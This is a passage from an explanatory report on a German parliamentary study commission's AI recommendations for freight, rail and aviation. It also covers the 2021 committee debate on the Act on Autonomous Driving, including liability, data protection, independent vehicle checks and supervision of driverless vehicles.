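For road freight, the group expected AI to make logistics more efficient, and it saw great potential in transport chains that combine ships, trains and lorries. Problems in these chains tend to occur when cargo is transferred. If a container ship is six hours late, the goods train leaves without its cargo and a lorry driver waits for goods that don't arrive. Software that predicts the delay a day ahead can book the containers onto a later train.

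In shipping, the group found that AI was still at a fairly early stage but developing quickly in individual processes. It wanted seaports and inland ports to build on the digital tools they already used for logistics and work schedules, and it expected AI to make maintenance more efficient. It called for more research, for instance on environmentally friendly supply chains, and wanted companies to start using existing solutions soon. These requests are sensible but cautious, and the short version makes no recommendation on crewless ships.

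Late containers are also a data problem, since the shipping company, port, railway and haulier each know only part of the journey. The German Act of 2026 does little about this. It helps hauliers with data on roadworks, closures, bridges and secure lorry parks, but it mainly covers roads, and the Greens regretted that focus in committee.

### An overloaded railway

The group expected AI to bring considerable progress on the railways in particular, in safety, efficiency, reliability and environmental performance. Since it blamed much of the railways' trouble on an overloaded network, the most useful applications are probably those that get more out of existing track. When one train is late, for example, software can calculate within seconds which of the following trains should go first, although it cannot relieve the shortage of track itself.

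On rail, the group addressed only Deutsche Bahn. It wanted the government and parliament to use the state's position as main owner to make the company adopt available AI as fast as possible and set milestones for future uses. The federal government owns all of the company's shares, but under German law the management board of a stock corporation runs the business on its own responsibility, so the owner has to work through the supervisory board, conditions on funding or new legislation. The group did not specify which of these to use, and it proposed no dates.

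Deutsche Bahn has since introduced AI in some places, including software that advises dispatchers on the Stuttgart suburban railway. But the share of long-distance trains that were on time fell from about 82 percent in 2020, when the pandemic kept many passengers away, to about 62 percent in 2024. Worn-out and crowded tracks caused much of the decline, so it does not show that the software failed, but it suggests that the group hoped for too much from AI on a network in this condition.

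The state has been lenient with Deutsche Bahn, which it owns, over sharing data. In its lobby register entry *Neufassung des IVSG* (2025), the company welcomed a central platform but asked for protection of commercially sensitive data and no duty to collect more data than EU law requires. The Left complained in committee that the final text exempted Deutsche Bahn's long-distance subsidiary, and that the company had so far shared its data only with Google. If so, parliament has exempted part of the company over which the state has most influence.

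### A single European sky

In aviation, the group discussed using AI for air traffic guidance, maintenance, logistics and air taxis, and to reduce environmental impact. It thought many of the gains would come only with a unified European airspace, the aim of the EU's Single European Sky project. National organisations control air traffic over Europe, each mainly in its own country's airspace. A program that finds the best route from Lisbon to Warsaw is of limited use if the controllers along the way plan only their own sections.

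The EU adopted a reform, Regulation (EU) 2024/2803, in October 2024 after more than ten years of negotiations. It is meant to coordinate the European network better and improve the performance of air traffic control. It has been in force since December 2024, but member states still choose who controls traffic in their airspace. As of 2026, Europe therefore has more common rules but still lacks the unified airspace that the group's hopes for AI depended on.

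The group called for globally binding technical standards, agreed through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. ICAO already sets standards, but a country can depart from one if it notifies the organisation. Governments would have to give up this freedom if standards were fully binding, and the group did not discuss why they should.

The chapter considered a broad public debate and high ethical standards indispensable for public acceptance of autonomous flight, but it did not specify what those standards should be. For example, they would have to cover where a pilotless air taxi with a failing engine should come down over a crowded city, and whether it may endanger people on the ground to save its passengers.

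## Where did members and parties disagree?

In one of the 71 dissenting votes in the October 2020 report, the Christian Democrats objected to the recommendations on data and law, which also affect transport. The parties argued in detail about driverless vehicles in May 2021, when the Bundestag's transport committee discussed the Act on Autonomous Driving. They disagreed mainly about liability for faulty software, the data that vehicles record, independent checks and private cars.

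### Dissent in the 2020 report

Members of a study commission who are outvoted on a passage can attach a dissenting vote to the report, and other members can reply to it. The AI report contains only six replies, so most dissents probably went unanswered. The number of dissents is a poor measure of how divided the commission was, because a dissent can concern a whole chapter or a single recommendation.

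The mobility group left minority views out of its September 2020 paper. It mentioned intensive discussions about data sharing, but not who disagreed. By contrast, a footnote in the business group's summary, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019), records that a minority considered only AI for the common good worth funding, not AI in general. The English summary of the whole report and the Social Democrats' press releases don't mention any dissent on the mobility chapter either, so only the full report can show whether members filed one.

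The Social Democrats' press releases were about jobs. When the commission published its short versions on work, mobility and media on 25 September 2020, the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020) dealt only with work. A month later Röspel listed four recommendations that his party had achieved, all on employment and social security. Neither text mentions what driverless buses would mean for bus drivers. Schröder, who had left the mobility group in January, compared the final report with 21 trade union demands, none of them specifically about transport. In the table he published with Röspel, he marks fifteen as met, four as partly met and two as unmet.

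### The Christian Democrats' dissent on data and law

Eight members of parliament and six experts signed the CDU/CSU group's dissent. It objects to the data chapter of the executive summary and to section 5.7 of the general part, which contains the recommendations on AI and law. The signatories included Metzler, Sauer, Ecker and Wieczorek, four of the five Christian Democrats who were full members of the mobility group when it finished its work.

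The Bundestag's English summary gives the names and the contested passages, but not the reasons. The two passages overlap in only one of the data chapter's seven recommendations, which comes from section 5.7 and concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The majority wanted to preserve its balance between data protection and innovation, and to clarify doubtful points partly through codes of conduct and certification. After five years, lawmakers would evaluate these voluntary commitments and replace them with legal rules if necessary. The same recommendation includes the possible criminal ban on identifying people in anonymised data.

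Data protection is therefore the most likely target of the dissent, but the overlap doesn't show whether the signatories found the text too strict or too lax. In transport, data protection matters most where vehicles record people. If the signatories instead objected to rights of access to data, their dissent would affect the mobility group's demand for freely available data more directly.

The same four members of the mobility group signed another CDU/CSU dissent, on the summary's chapter about people and society. That chapter includes the mobility group's recommendation to treat transport as a whole. But the dissent also opposes the recommendations on media markets, and the chapter proposes a digital tax on platforms, so transport was probably not the reason for the dissent.

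### The votes of May 2021

Seven former members of the mobility group sat on the transport committee in 2021. Felix Schreiner, Arno Klare, Daniela Kluckert and Andreas Wagner were full members, and Stefan Sauer, Ulrich Lange and Anke Domscheit-Berg were deputies. Klare and Wagner questioned experts at the committee's hearing on 3 May 2021, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Redigiertes Wortprotokoll der 111. Sitzung* (2021). The speakers from the other four parliamentary groups had not worked on the chapter. Criticism of the bill in 2021 is not evidence that the same person or party had objected to the chapter in 2020.

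On 19 May 2021 the committee voted on the bill, the governing parties' amendments and two opposition motions. The FDP asked for practical rules on technical supervision, independent inspections and protection for existing trials. The Greens demanded a new bill with climate goals and different rules on liability and data. The committee report of the Deutscher Bundestag records these votes:

| Parliamentary group | Amended bill | Amendments | FDP motion | Green motion |
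|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | for | for | against | against |
| SPD | for | for | against | against |
| FDP | for | for | for | against |
| Greens | abstained | abstained | for | for |
| Die Linke | against | abstained | abstained | abstained |
| AfD | against | against | abstained | against |

The Christian Democrats praised the bill as unique in the world, while the Social Democrats called it unique in Europe. The AfD and the Left voted against it. The AfD welcomed the initiative but found the bill only partly usable, mainly because of liability for software. The Left objected that the bill allowed the technology in private cars and did too little against hacking.

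### Liability for software

In 2020 the commission's majority considered existing liability law basically suitable for AI and saw no urgent need for new rules. But it wanted standards to make the processes inside AI systems traceable, so that people could prove what had happened.

At the hearing in 2021, Marion Jungbluth of the consumer federation vzbv called for new rules under which the manufacturer would bear most of the liability, followed by the technical supervisor, with the keeper as a last resort. The bill left the keeper as the main party liable and also made the keeper responsible for technical supervision, although the safety of a driverless car increasingly depends on its software. Keepers would be liable if they failed to install an update, but the bill did not expressly make manufacturers liable for failing to provide one. Jungbluth accepted that the change could not happen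 quickly and asked for a commission in the next parliamentary term to prepare it.

The Greens also wanted to hold manufacturers and supervisors more responsible, because vehicle keepers can neither see how the technology works nor influence it. The FDP wanted the supervisor's own liability clarified. The AfD's central question was whether the software company, the carmaker or the state, which sets the conditions for certification, should pay for errors in the driving software. The Christian Democrats replied that liability would always end up being a matter of insurance.

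That is largely true for accident victims, because the keeper's insurer pays even if the software was at fault. But Jungbluth was also concerned with preventing accidents. If the insurer fails to recover the money from the manufacturer, the manufacturer has less financial reason to improve the software. Martin Schmitz of the transport operators' association VDV made the narrower request that manufacturers rather than operators be responsible for testing software and updates.

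### Faces, cameras and accident data

Driverless vehicles that use cameras film passers-by. Stefan Hessel, a lawyer who chaired the association Algoright, told the committee that this involves processing personal data even if software anonymises the images almost instantly. Under the GDPR, whoever is responsible for the processing has to inform the people filmed and identify themselves. A private keeper would therefore have to give her name and address to the pedestrians her vehicle passes, which is hardly workable. Hessel proposed dropping this duty where a certified system anonymises the images. He also wanted the manufacturer to be responsible for the data, partly because manufacturers need the data to find security flaws.

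The Greens wanted to prevent vehicles from constantly sending manufacturers personal data about keepers, passengers and supervisors. They also wanted vehicles to delete data about other road users quickly. Like Jungbluth, they called for a single law on mobility data. Jungbluth argued that lawmakers kept writing separate rules for emergency calls, travel information and passenger transport that did not fit together.

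Road safety experts, however, wanted vehicles to supply more data about their surroundings. Jürgen Bönninger, who ran the company FSD Fahrzeugsystemdaten, asked for anonymised samples showing whether a traffic light was red, which signs applied and how far away other vehicles were. The vehicle's own speed and position are not enough to judge whether it drove correctly. Anonymisation can reduce the conflict with privacy, but if the vehicle immediately deletes all data about its surroundings, investigators lose evidence they may need after an accident.

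The amendments addressed some of this. People involved in a legal claim after an accident may demand the relevant data from the vehicle's keeper, but must delete the data once they no longer need it. For research and other public purposes, the motor transport authority (KBA) may share only non-personal data, and only with universities, research institutes and certain public authorities. Manufacturers must explain the privacy settings in simple language and let keepers choose how the vehicle stores and transmits data.

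### Independent checks and hacking

The bill required manufacturers to declare that their vehicles met the legal requirements, and several critics feared that this declaration would largely be enough for a permit. The FDP, the Greens and Walter Eichendorf, president of the German Road Safety Council, wanted independent experts to check it. Bönninger thought the bill was probably just unclear on this point. He noted that drivers have to pass a test even though most would call themselves good drivers. The amendments allowed the transport ministry to regulate how the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) tests and assesses vehicles. The committee rejected the FDP motion, which would also have guaranteed an outside inspection.

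Dirk Spaniel of the AfD suggested a standard catalogue of perhaps thousands of traffic situations for simulated tests. Bönninger agreed that simulations were necessary but said a fixed list would not work because researchers keep recording new situations. He preferred a growing database, with a good ordinary human driver as the benchmark. This standard is demanding because ordinary drivers also compensate for other people's mistakes.

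Bönninger and Eichendorf wanted checks to continue after a vehicle had its permit. Bönninger argued that learner drivers hear about their mistakes from instructors and angry cyclists, so some authority has to point out the mistakes of driverless vehicles. Eichendorf wanted the KBA to monitor these vehicles in traffic, approve safety-relevant updates in advance and withdraw permits in an emergency. Peter Liggesmeyer, who headed a Fraunhofer institute for software engineering, added that systems that learn in service change gradually. The bill had no rules on who would check these changes.

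Liggesmeyer still supported the bill because it limited driverless vehicles to defined areas with technical supervision, which he called islands of reduced complexity. In a busy city centre without such limits, he expected a vehicle to be unsafe, stop constantly or drive very slowly. He did not know when the technology would overcome this, and thought nobody else did either. Small changes to a traffic sign could mislead recognition software even if a person could still read it easily.

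Wagner, from the Left, feared that terrorists could take over vehicles remotely without risking their own lives. Hessel considered extortion a more likely motive, with criminals locking a vehicle's software until someone pays. He also warned that attackers could deceive the cameras with altered signs or images projected from a drone. The governing parties amended the bill so that the radio link must be protected and the vehicle must stop safely if someone gains unauthorised access to that link. The amendment does not cover attacks that deceive the cameras.

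### Public transport and private cars

Wagner, a former deputy member of the mobility group, was sceptical in 2021 about the driverless rural public transport that the group had recommended. He cited the cost of the technology and gaps in rural internet coverage, and expected hardly any savings on staff because supervisors would replace the drivers. Barbara Lenz of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) expected clear savings because operators would need fewer supervisors than drivers. Wagner's parliamentary group thought the technology would need at least another 15 years.

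Who is right depends largely on how many vehicles one person can supervise. Schmitz thought the bill came too close to replacing each driver with a supervisor, and asked that one person be allowed to supervise several vehicles. Klare, a Social Democrat from the mobility group, compared the task with air traffic control. On the busiest day up to then, 750 controllers had handled 11,000 flights, or about 15 each. Berlin had 1.3 million registered cars. If a third of them were driverless, the same ratio would require almost 30,000 supervisors, though fewer in practice because the cars would not all be on the road at once. Supervision on this scale is easier to imagine for a bus fleet than for private cars. The FDP hoped that bus drivers could move into these jobs if the required qualifications were reasonable.

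Jungbluth considered the bill sensible for transport companies but unsuitable for private owners. She described an ordinary consumer who spends €150,000 on a driverless car. The owner would then have to check it every day, have it fully inspected every 90 days, apply for an operating area and arrange technical supervision, at a cost of perhaps €1,000 a month. The only use the bill offered private owners was to let the car park itself. She and the Greens wanted separate rules for private owners. Lenz and Liggesmeyer opposed limiting the Act to public transport, and Lenz argued that other laws should decide which vehicles a city wants on its streets.

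The parties also disagreed about the effect on traffic. The Left expected driverless cars to increase it. The Greens saw great potential in shuttles to railway stations, but warned in their motion that growth in car travel could outweigh the benefits. In a study they cited, the think tank Agora Verkehrswende estimated that automated driving could improve efficiency by four to ten percent by 2050. If car travel grew by one percent a year, it would cancel out even a ten percent gain in about eleven years. Schmitz was more optimistic and cited a Stuttgart study in which automated vehicles, closely linked with public transport, could replace about nine in ten vehicles.

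Hessel pointed out that companies had also promoted electric scooters as a way to reach the station, but people mostly rode them in city centres, where public transport was already good. Driverless shuttles could end up in the same places unless operators have a reason to serve the countryside. The committee rejected the Greens' motion, so the bill still covered private keepers and gave them much the same duties as a bus company.
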